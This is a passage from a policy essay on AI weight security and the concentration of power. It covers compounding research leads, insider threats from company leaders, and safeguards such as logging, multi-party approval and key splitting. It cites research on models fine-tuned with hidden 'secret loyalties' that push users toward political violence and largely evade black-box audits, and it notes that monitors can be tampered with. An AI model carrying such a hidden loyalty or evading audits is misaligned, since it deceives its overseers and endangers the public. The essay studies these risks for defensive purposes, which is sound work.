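METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. It appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building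 AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The table shows how far ahead a four-month lead would put the leader at these speeds if the follower made the same progress four months later.

| Leader's speed compared with the earlier pace | Size of a four-month lead, in months of progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| No acceleration | 4 |
| 1.4 times (estimate that includes other companies' models) | 5.6 |
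| 2 times (main estimate for Anthropic) | 8 |
| 2.9 times (top of the range for Anthropic) | 11.6 |
| 9 times (three years' progress in four months) | 36 |

The lead would grow further if the follower didn't speed up at all. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and progresses twice as fast as the follower. Over the next six months, the leader makes twelve months of progress at the follower's pace while the follower makes six, so the lead grows to ten months.

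Nobody has shown that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals like this. Other companies also use AI in their research, and METR's lower figure might reflect slower acceleration elsewhere or a different way of drawing the trend. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a simple extrapolation, which he calls naive, puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

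Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, so after two years a rival needs only about a ninth as much. But the cost of developing a frontier model grows about two and a half times larger each year. Cheaper training therefore helps a small company eventually match today's best model, but doesn't help it much in matching the best model available by then.

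Distillation would also become less useful if leads began to compound. Rivals can distil only models they can query, and a company whose best model was rapidly improving its successor might well keep that model for its own researchers. Rivals could still distil the older model on sale, but they would fall further behind each month unless they had enough chips and good enough researchers to speed up their own work.

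### What a theft adds

If capability spreads without theft, the thief's danger (*t*) and the restraint it places on the holder (*c*) in the formula *R* = *h* + *q*(*t* − *c*) should count only what the theft adds beyond the model the thief would have had anyway. Suppose a rival's own model already gives it three-quarters of the power that a stolen one would, both to seize control and to restrain the holder. A theft then adds only a quarter as much danger and restraint as it would if the rival had no model.

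In the earlier example with a dangerous thief, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 10% lowered the overall risk by 0.8 percentage points. It would now lower the risk by only 0.2 points. In the example with a dangerous holder, the same cut raised the risk by 1.6 points, and it would now raise the risk by only 0.4 points.

If rivals reliably catch up within months, people on both sides are probably exaggerating how much weight security affects the concentration of power. China would soon have a model almost as good as the one it had failed to steal, and an AI company's chief executive would soon face rivals with comparable AI whether or not the company's weights had leaked. Weight security would still be worth having because it would give defenders a few months to repair software before criminals could use similar hacking abilities, but that benefit has little to do with concentrated power.

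If leads compound, weight security matters much more. Theft might then be the only quick way for anyone else to get a model close to the holder's, and preventing it could leave a company or government with no serious rival. Whether that would be good or bad depends on who holds the weights and who is likely to steal them.

For models already on sale, a lag of four to seven months suggests that a theft would change the balance of power only modestly. Stealing an unreleased model used for AI research could change it much more, and the effect could grow if the acceleration at Anthropic continues.

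## Whether security can restrain the people in charge

An AI company's leaders don't need to steal its unreleased models, because they can ask for access and expect to get it. Security that stops every thief could still leave those leaders free to use the world's most powerful model for their own ends, unless the rules they write also apply to them.

Security rules often don't apply to the people in charge. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might expose them. A security team whose job includes refusing engineers' requests for the weights would be disobeying its employer if it refused the chief executive. Leaders could even cite security as their reason for keeping a model to themselves, since a model is harder to leak when fewer people can use it.

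Davidson told Filan in the podcast *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice. He also said that security specialists concentrate on stopping people from copying the weights, while preventing coups depends much more on stopping people from editing them. Few cases of successful sabotage are known, but Banerjee argues in an essay that nobody hears about the most successful ones.

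For now, a chief executive probably can't retrain a frontier model without engineers, so a rule that stops engineers from doing it secretly also hinders the chief executive. But if AI systems take over the engineers' work, a leader may no longer need anyone who could refuse. The security measures that Davidson and colleagues propose are partly a way to keep refusal possible.

### The proposed measures

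Davidson and colleagues want security that stops even the most senior insiders from using guardrail-free models without authorisation, or from training secret loyalties into any model.

Staff could be required to use guardrail-free models through an interface that logs and monitors every request, so that a leader could not plan a coup with such a model in private. But a log is useful only if someone independent reads it. Reviewing it afterwards helps much less if a plotter needs only one harmful answer, which might be true of a model that controls weapons. A company's lawyers may also prefer to keep fewer logs, because courts can demand them as evidence. If another AI system does the monitoring, someone could tamper with that system too, so *a research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests that defenders may need monitoring tools from an independent source.

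A company could instead prevent misuse of guardrail-free models by not training them, but safety researchers need them to find out what a system could do if it didn't refuse. Anthropic, for example, used a guardrail-free version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology. As a compromise, Davidson and colleagues suggest making these versions only for particular tests and perhaps deleting them afterwards. A leader would then have to get a new one approved rather than use an existing one.

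Multi-party authorisation requires several people to approve such a request. Suppose a request is improper, and each of three approvers has a 50% chance of agreeing to it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 12.5%. If two of them follow the third, it is 50%. The rule therefore protects against a chief executive only if some of the approvers don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs. After the Enron scandal, the United States restricted auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit for a similar reason.

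Separation of duties splits the work of making a model among different teams. One team might write the document describing how the model should behave, while a second writes general code for turning such documents into training examples. A third team would produce the examples for a particular model, and a fourth would train it. Someone on only one of these teams would find it much harder to give the model a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to control these stages even after AI can do all the work.

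The weakness is that all four teams report to the same chief executive. Dividing the work also means that fewer people understand the whole process. Banerjee and Aarne warn that splitting up work on the filters that remove malicious training data slows that work and concentrates power among the few researchers who know how the filters fit together. If only the company's leaders can see every stage, separating the teams could make it harder for anyone else to notice what the leaders are doing.

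Davidson and colleagues also want several people to review all the code used to develop a model. A sophisticated secret loyalty may need very specific code, which another reviewer could notice. They concede that two people could conspire to write and approve it. Review also gets harder as AI writes more of the code, because people can't read it all carefully and the AI reviewers might have the same secret loyalty as the AI that wrote it. Davidson suggested to Filan that a rival company's separately trained AI could check the code instead.

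The last measure is a digital fingerprint, or hash, a short code calculated from the whole weight file. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. If people record it in several safe places right after training, they can later check whether anyone has altered the model. But they can't tell from it whether someone added a secret loyalty during training. Banerjee and Aarne explain that fingerprints are much less useful at that stage, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Keeping a full record of every step would probably take too much storage. They hope developers will learn to make training runs exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun one and compare the results.

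Davidson has also suggested that companies deposit a copy of each model's weights securely outside the company. Examiners could test the copy years later with better methods, and the company couldn't destroy the evidence. Filan replied that examiners would have to know that the deposited model was the one the company was running, and Davidson agreed that they would need to compare fingerprints. A chief executive might hesitate to plant a loyalty in a model if somebody could discover it three years later, but only if courts or rivals would still be strong enough to act.

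### The problem of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model changes its weights and so its fingerprint. Engineers do this constantly for ordinary research, so a company can't treat each change as an attack. Yet any round of fine-tuning could remove a model's guardrails or give it a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. They suggest logging all fine-tuning and automatically testing each model afterwards, but warn that someone might design the fine-tuning so that the model passes the tests.

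In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how hard it is to find a secret loyalty in a model. They fine-tuned three sizes of an open-weight model, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user already held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, including through political violence. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The models gave this encouragement in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations involving a different politician.

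The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models in five ways, without looking at the weights or the training data. When the questions didn't mention the politician, they found nothing, even if the questioner knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the questioner knew the politician's name, the best result was 5 revealing answers out of 30. In versions trained mostly on ordinary conversation, the best result was 1 out of 30.

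This result is slightly less discouraging for anyone worried about chief executives, because there are few suspects. An auditor could ask a model about the chief executive, the other founders and the president by name, and a few strange answers might be enough to start an investigation. But the models tested were small and had one narrow loyalty, and a more capable model might be better at hiding a broader one.

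Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger used an AI monitor to rate samples of the data for concerning content. It picked out examples of the planted behaviour even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. But the examples openly encouraged extreme acts, which made them easier to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne describe another experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out the planted examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked.

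To prevent secret loyalties, a company should therefore probably put more effort into controlling who can fine-tune a model, and on what data, than into questioning the model afterwards.

### Hardware protection and the people who hold the keys

Some of these rules would be harder to switch off if the chips enforced them. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area of the chip, and even the people who run the computer can't read them there. The chip can also prove to outsiders which software it is running. *AI Security Priorities* reports that chipmakers and cloud companies already offer versions of this. In principle, a company could set up its chips to decrypt a model only while approved logging software was running. A chief executive would then be unable to turn off the log and keep using the model.

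The same agenda proposes a stronger device, a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. It would accept requests and return answers but have no command for copying the weights out, so even someone who controlled all the surrounding software couldn't take them. According to the agenda, the complete device is likely several years away. Leading firms estimate that protection against physical tampering by a major state would take 18 months to four years to develop.

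Such a module could prevent anyone from making a private copy, but it wouldn't by itself stop a chief executive from using the model privately, because they could still send it requests. The company would also need rules about who may send requests and who sees the log. And somebody has to train the model elsewhere before loading it into the module, so the model could already have a secret loyalty.

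The agenda leaves open who would create, hold and replace the keys that encrypt the weights. In today's confidential computing, the hardware vendor does this by default, but the agenda says that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement. If the chief executive's staff hold all the keys, the hardware mainly protects the company from everyone else. Giving the keys to the chipmaker moves the same problem to another company, and giving them to the government could let a president decide who uses the best AI.

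A company could instead divide the keys. Suppose it gives one key each to its security team, its board, an outside auditor, a regulator and a court, and any three keyholders can authorise a change. A chief executive who controlled both the security team and the board would still need one more key. If the rule required four keys, the chief executive would need two more, but any two keyholders could then block an urgent repair. Dividing the keys would also do little to restrain a government that could legally order the other keyholders to cooperate.

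### A chief executive who wants a private copy

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company wants a version of its best unreleased model with no guardrails and no monitoring. The company is very well protected against outsiders. It keeps the weights on isolated servers, limits how fast data can leave, and requires two people to approve access.

The security team designed these controls to stop spies, however, and the chief executive can grant exemptions. The chief executive says that a confidential project needs its own copy of the model. The head of security approves the request, and a deputy gives the second approval. An engineer then sets up the copy without the usual logging, using the guardrail-free version that safety researchers already use. No data leaves the building, so no alarm goes off. Three employees know about the copy, and each can easily believe that it is legitimate.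 The board does not know about it, and outsiders do not have the access they would need to find out.

Now suppose the company has also adopted measures that bind insiders. Guardrail-free versions exist only during approved tests, so the chief executive would need someone to make a new one. That requires a round of fine-tuning approved by two separate teams and an outside reviewer whom the chief executive can't dismiss. The chips will run the model only with logging software that reports to the board's auditor, and three of the five keyholders would have to agree to change that. The chief executive can still ask, but the request now reaches several people who don't work for the chief executive. They can refuse, and they will know what the chief executive wanted.

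The chief executive could try to persuade these people, replace them or get the rules changed, all of which would take longer and involve more people than the exemption did. Or the chief executive could keep using the ordinary model, with its guardrails and log, for anything that seems lawful. Davidson and colleagues note that some ways of misusing AI to prepare for a coup look much like legal lobbying, so even very good security would leave a leader some ways to gain power.

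They also recommend testing the whole arrangement by having a team try to get a guardrail-free model and plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. To check whether security can restrain the company's leaders, the test should include orders from the top. If someone playing the chief executive can get an exemption by insisting, the company's security doesn't yet restrain them.

### What exists today

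No leading company has publicly described security that would bind its chief executive like this. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards to be robust to malicious people inside and outside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders would require more than it had achieved, and Anthropic's August report still excluded such insiders.

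The law requires somewhat more openness but sets few firm standards. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, follow it, and report on those risks regularly. Neither state specifies how good the plan must be. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems or commit sabotage.

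*Risk Reporting* proposes that companies tell regulators roughly how many insiders can use the most capable internal models, fine-tune them or access their weights, and how many can use versions with weaker guardrails. Companies would also say whether they log all internal use. Most of this would be confidential, because a malicious employee could learn from it.

A regulator who saw that only the chief executive and two aides could use a company's best model would have good reason to ask why. But much of the other evidence in the proposal is more useful for assessing ordinary employees. It includes background checks before hiring and the number of staff whom the company has flagged as possible risks, who are unlikely to include the chief executive.

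An AI company's board can also restrain its leaders, and Davidson and colleagues want boards that are strong and independent enough to do so. But a board can't dismiss a chief executive over a private copy of a model it doesn't know about, so it needs its own way to see who is using the company's models.

The best-known recent insider case involves someone much more junior, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found the device on 30 September and put a camera in the room, which later filmed the engineer checking behind the television where the device had been. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that they had improperly accessed or taken any weights,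 source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer planned to do with any recordings.

If the accusation is true, OpenAI's security worked fairly well against an employee who seems to have wanted to overhear conversations. That is weak evidence of how it would work against a chief executive, who would already be part of those conversations. The company also chose to install the camera and call the FBI. If its leaders were the suspects, they might be the ones deciding whether to do either.

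### Whether a leader could simply remove the rules

A determined leader can get rid of all these measures. A chief executive can dismiss the head of security, put the separate teams under one manager and announce that the company can no longer accept the delay. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards while seizing power, but they still expect the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially.

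Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader who wants to remove a safeguard faces obstacles. Some safeguards give influence to other powerful people, who might fight to keep them. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own. A leader also needs an excuse, and "this slows down our researchers" is much more convincing if it is true. They therefore want security measures that barely affect productivity, which are easier to adopt and harder to justify removing.

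Removing a rule can also warn others. If a chief executive suddenly abolishes the outside reviewer's veto, the reviewer will notice, and the board may too. The warning is useful only if they have time to act on it. If AI research were moving as fast as Davidson fears, a company might go from a modest lead to an overwhelming one before its board could meet.

The argument about cost is weaker when the leader is a head of state. Davidson told Filan that AI companies could be in a weak position if the executive branch demanded models without guardrails for the government and the army. A contract that forbids such models helps only while courts enforce it and the company is willing to insist on it.

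Their best argument is that many leaders may never plan a coup unless an easy chance comes along. They imagine a leader who seriously considers one only after asking a guardrail-free model for advice and getting a plan for seizing power that would be easy to deny. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up." He thought company leaders were quite likely to use AI to increase their influence a little, but much less likely to do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty.

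Nobody knows how many potential plotters are opportunists of this kind, but the safeguards can be worthwhile even if they stop only a minority of them. In the earlier example with a dangerous holder, stopping about one in six would cancel the added danger from preventing theft.

Davidson and colleagues also hope that leaders will accept such limits while they don't yet know who will have the most powerful AI. A chief executive who fears that a rival will build it first has a selfish reason to want rules that bind every company's leaders. That reason disappears once their own company is far ahead, so the rules would have to be in place before then.

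## Whether weight security brings secrecy and narrower access

Rules that bind a company's leaders work only if people outside the leadership know enough to enforce them. Weight security could leave those people knowing less, because a company that worries about theft may also tell fewer people what its models can do and let fewer people use them. Those decisions are separate from securing the weights, which only stops people from copying a model, though critics often treat all three as one policy.

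Anthropic locks the weights of all its models, but it has made different decisions about how much to disclose and who can use them. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public. It withheld Mythos Preview from general sale but published a 244-page model card for it, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling. Outsiders know little about Model 2, an internal model, except that it exists.

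### Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in an April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, that security, secrecy and narrower access tend to go together in practice. As a company gets closer to AI that can do most intellectual work, its models become more tempting to steal, so it tightens security and tells staff only what they need to know for their own jobs. Soon only the company's leaders, some of its researchers and perhaps a few officials know what the newest systems can do. If those systems are far better than any others in the world, this small group has unprecedented power, and hardly anyone else knows enough to object.

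Kokotajlo pointed out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Congress paid for the atomic bomb largely without knowing it. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the project's plants, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. The War Department told a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, when it needed their help to keep the project funded. Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, when Soviet agents had already been sending reports from Los Alamos for months.

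The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked best against people who relied on being told about it. Spies looked for other ways to get information, but a legislator who has never heard of a project can't ask about it. Compartmentalization also weakened the check that a large workforce is supposed to provide through its ability to refuse. Most of the project's 130,000 workers didn't know they were building an atomic bomb, so they couldn't have refused to build it.

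However, the army was hiding a weapon in wartime and had nothing to sell. AI companies want customers and investors to know how good their models are. This incentive would be weaker if a company could earn more by using its best model than by selling it, or if a government were paying for the work.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that guarding the weights leads to hiding what the model can do. A company could let only 20 or 30 engineers handle the weights, as some of RAND's experts wanted, and still let all its employees use the model through a logged interface and see its test results. Good security might even make a company more open. If it can't protect a model, it has a reason to hide impressive results, since thieves could learn from them what is worth stealing. Cryptographers have long followed a similar principle. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should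 remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Kokotajlo proposes a middle course in which companies would tell the public what their newest systems can do and let many researchers work with them, while keeping the weights secure. This seems feasible with companies' current security. It would be harder at RAND's highest security level, which would narrow access because outside researchers would have to travel to the model and the company couldn't sell it to the public.

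Even a short period of secrecy could matter if AI research speeds up. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for about six months. If progress were nine times faster, as in Davidson's fast scenario, six weeks of secrecy would hide about a year of progress at the ordinary pace.

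*Risk Reporting* also predicts that companies will become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. A company would have that motive even if nobody tried to steal its weights.

### Who got to use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It produced 181 usable attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had produced two. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

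Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic chose them all and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners didn't need a copy of the weights because they could send requests to the model through Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service.

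By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the slow part. Still, the programme probably made some important systems safer, including from anyone who might use hacking to help seize power. The head start would be short, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

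Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards first. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 it had chosen were well under 1% of that number.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly. They objected that a private company was deciding alone whose infrastructure to defend first, although hospital patients and others would suffer if it chose badly. They thought 50 companies couldn't replace the expertise of the whole research community, especially in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. They also wanted better evidence, because Anthropic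 had published 244 pages about the model without saying how often it reported flaws that weren't there. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the model's successes were typical.

OpenAI criticised Glasswing indirectly when it announced its own security programme, which it said would avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access." Schneier and Lie note that OpenAI also declined to release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the public. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* suggests giving Glasswing its own board and funding, independent of Anthropic. An independent board would address the complaint about private control better than adding more partners, because without one Anthropic would still choose the partners.

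The US government soon sought to limit access too. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to an earlier plan to expand the programme to about 120 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 or the new Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It also says the government had given no specific details in writing and seemed to be worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

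Two weeks later, the commerce secretary allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For the next few days, he alone decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

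Securing the weights made this much control possible, since no customer had a copy to fall back on. But it didn't cause the narrow access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights, yet Anthropic limited only Mythos 5 to chosen partners because it feared what people would do with the model's hacking abilities. It would have had that fear even if it had not been worried about weight theft.

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) concedes that temporarily restricting a model like Mythos may have been right. Its greater concern is that a less scrupulous company could use the precedent to justify keeping AI to itself. Access has since become a little less dependent on invitations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists can apply to use the latest version, though Anthropic still decides whom to accept.

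### The evidence METR could not publish

Outside evaluators can learn things about a company that the public can't, but the company may control what they publish. At the start of its November 2026 report on the doubled pace of Anthropic's progress, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's evaluators had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They also examined internal data on staffing, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Lorica points out, however, that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased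 models.

Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue.

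Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from knowing which parts of its research were speeding up and why. But the same evidence would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic's lead is likely to grow, one of the most important facts for assessing the risk of concentrated power. Outsiders also can't check whether each redaction was necessary.

These redactions have little to do with protecting the weights, since nobody could run Claude with a table of research data or interview notes. Anthropic was protecting knowledge about how to build models, which Aschenbrenner in 2024 considered more urgent to protect than weights. If a government followed his advice, it would probably get many more reports redacted like this one. It would have no reason to hide the same evidence if it only required companies to secure their weights.

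Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies, while the later study examined how Anthropic's research was speeding up, so more of the later study's evidence was commercially valuable.

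METR could still correct the public's impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a doubling, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. Both versions might be defensible, but they would give readers quite different impressions.

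In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. An auditor can therefore contradict a company without publishing all the evidence, though the public must trust the auditor. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Legislators would then know more than Congress did about the atomic bomb, and the company would not have to show the same material to its competitors.

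### Auditors with deeper access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such investigations routine. Independent auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security against non-public evidence, including the inner workings of its models, its training methods, its decisions about who gets computing power, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company might show its most sensitive material to only a few auditors, only at its offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

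The public would get a summary or a redacted report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. Giving it to a regulator matters if the chief executive is under suspicion. Brundage and colleagues also want rules against companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, and alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

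They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second level, where auditors have more access and look at the whole organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A chief executive who hid a private copy of a model would be deceiving the auditors, so today's audits might well miss it.

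The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A leader's attempt to seize power could count as misuse, but Brundage and colleagues give cyberattacks as their example. An auditor looking for a coup would need to ask more specific questions, such as who had used the most chips in the past month and which projects the board hadn't heard of. Records of computing use would be especially useful because a large secret project is hard to run without computing power.

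### What it costs to let more people in

Each additional person who learns a company's secrets might leak them. How much this matters depends on whether that person can copy the weights or only knows things about the model.

Outsiders who use a company's model or read its documents on the company's own computers add very little to the chance that somebody steals the weights, as long as they can't copy the weight file. The main exception is information about the security itself, such as who holds the keys, which could help a thief. Leaks of other confidential information are a separate risk. If a company shares such information with 100 outsiders, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking some of it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, which is a serious problem if a single fact could ruin the company.

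Some auditors may need to study a model's weights to look for a secret loyalty. If 30 employees already have access, adding three auditors would increase that number by a tenth. The risk would grow by less than that if the auditors ran their tests on the company's machines and couldn't take the weights away. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a team much smaller than 100 can learn a lot in a few months.

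Structured access carries different risks, because researchers can misuse the model or collect its answers to train another one. *The Mythos Paradox* warns that every partner in Glasswing was also a target for foreign spies, who might find it much easier to break into a medium-sized partner than into Anthropic. That is a good reason to check the partners' security. But a spy inside a partner's network could use the model only until Anthropic noticed, like the contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April.

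Publishing what a model can do gives nobody new access to it. Thieves may learn that the model is worth stealing, and rivals may learn that a certain ability is possible, but they can't learn how to reproduce it from a test score. *Risk Reporting* calls for a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. California and New York let companies report every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which would be too slow if research sped up as much as Davidson fears.

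Both American and Chinese rivals could use a company's leaked research secrets, so a leak might help an autocracy but might also weaken that company's hold on the best AI. The company has good commercial reasons to prevent both outcomes, but the public doesn't always lose when one company's lead shrinks.

Protecting whistleblowers doesn't let anyone new into a company's secrets until an employee makes a report, and that report can go to a regulator rather than the press. California's law already protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. But employees can report only what they know, and dividing information into compartments limits what they know. In the earlier example, the three employees who knew about the chief executive's private copy would be more likely to speak up if the company gave all its staff a list of which models existed and who was allowed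 to use them without guardrails, and that list would be of almost no use to a thief.

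## Whether weight security encourages racing and a single national project

Weight security can also affect the concentration of power indirectly. It changes how much a country expects to gain by building powerful AI before its rivals, and it gives governments a reason to merge AI companies. Even perfect security could therefore speed up the race or reduce several projects to one.

### A bigger prize for winning

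If a country expects its rival to steal whatever models it builds, being first matters little to either country. Good security makes being first matter more, which gives both countries more reason to hurry.

Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing if nobody steals anything, and a theft makes the two countries equal. If the loser has a chance *q* of stealing the weights, the prize for winning is 100(1 − *q*). That is only 20 when *q* is 80%, but 90 when *q* is 10%. (These numbers are examples, not estimates.)

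When one country improves its security, the prize for winning the race can rise for both. Suppose being the only country with the model is worth 100, sharing it is worth 50 and going without is worth nothing, and the loser has an 80% chance of stealing the winner's model. Winning is then worth 60 on average and losing is worth 40, so the prize, which is the difference between them, is 20. Now suppose the United States cuts China's chance of theft to 10%, while Chinese security stays the same. For the United States, winning is now worth 95 and losing is still worth 40. For China, winning is still worth 60, but losing is worth only 5. The prize has risen to 55 for both countries.

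Jordan's *Hot Take* makes a similar argument. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit by training one, and only a rich group that wanted everyone to have the AI would pay for the training. If nobody could steal models, companies and countries would have a huge incentive to invest and race. But Jordan was puzzled that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build artificial general intelligence, even though foreign states could almost certainly steal its models.

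The likely explanation is that a theft destroys only part of the prize. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model doesn't take the company's customers, and its copy soon goes out of date. If a theft removed only half of the winner's advantage, better security that cut *q* from 80% to 10% would raise the prize by a little over half, from 60 to 95, instead of more than quadrupling it.

Weight security probably affects racing between governments more than racing between companies, because governments care more about what a rival army could do with a copy of the weights. Even between governments, the effect may be modest. If both countries are already building AI about as fast as their chips and electricity allow, a greater reward for getting ahead can't speed them up much.

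### A safer lead once ahead

In a 2024 Forethought note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect better security to reduce racing. Like Aschenbrenner, they think a large lead leaves time for precautions. Security in effect makes the lead larger, because the leader no longer has to allow for losing it to theft. They even think faster American development could reduce racing later, since the United States would have more time to spare.

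Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead and wants to spend six of those months testing its most capable model. If there is an 80% chance that its rival will steal the model and catch up, the leader will probably lose its advantage by pausing. If the chance is 10%, it can probably finish the tests and still be six months ahead.

Both arguments can be right because they apply at different times. The value of winning affects how hard countries race before either has the model, and the security of the winner's lead affects whether it can slow down afterwards without being overtaken. For example, better American security could make both countries hurry for two years and then let the United States spend much of the third year on precautions.

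The benefit of securing weights depends on how close the race is. If the two countries finish within weeks of each other, both have rushed and neither has enough of a lead to slow down. A clear leader could take its time if it chose to, but one that wanted power might use the extra months to extend its lead instead.

Racing may raise the risk of concentrated power because, according to Hadshar and Davidson, preventing coups takes time and investment, which a project in a hurry may not spare. A racing company might drop safeguards that make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model, such as a second reviewer or separate training teams. But a leader with plenty of time would not necessarily adopt them either.

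### The security case for a merger

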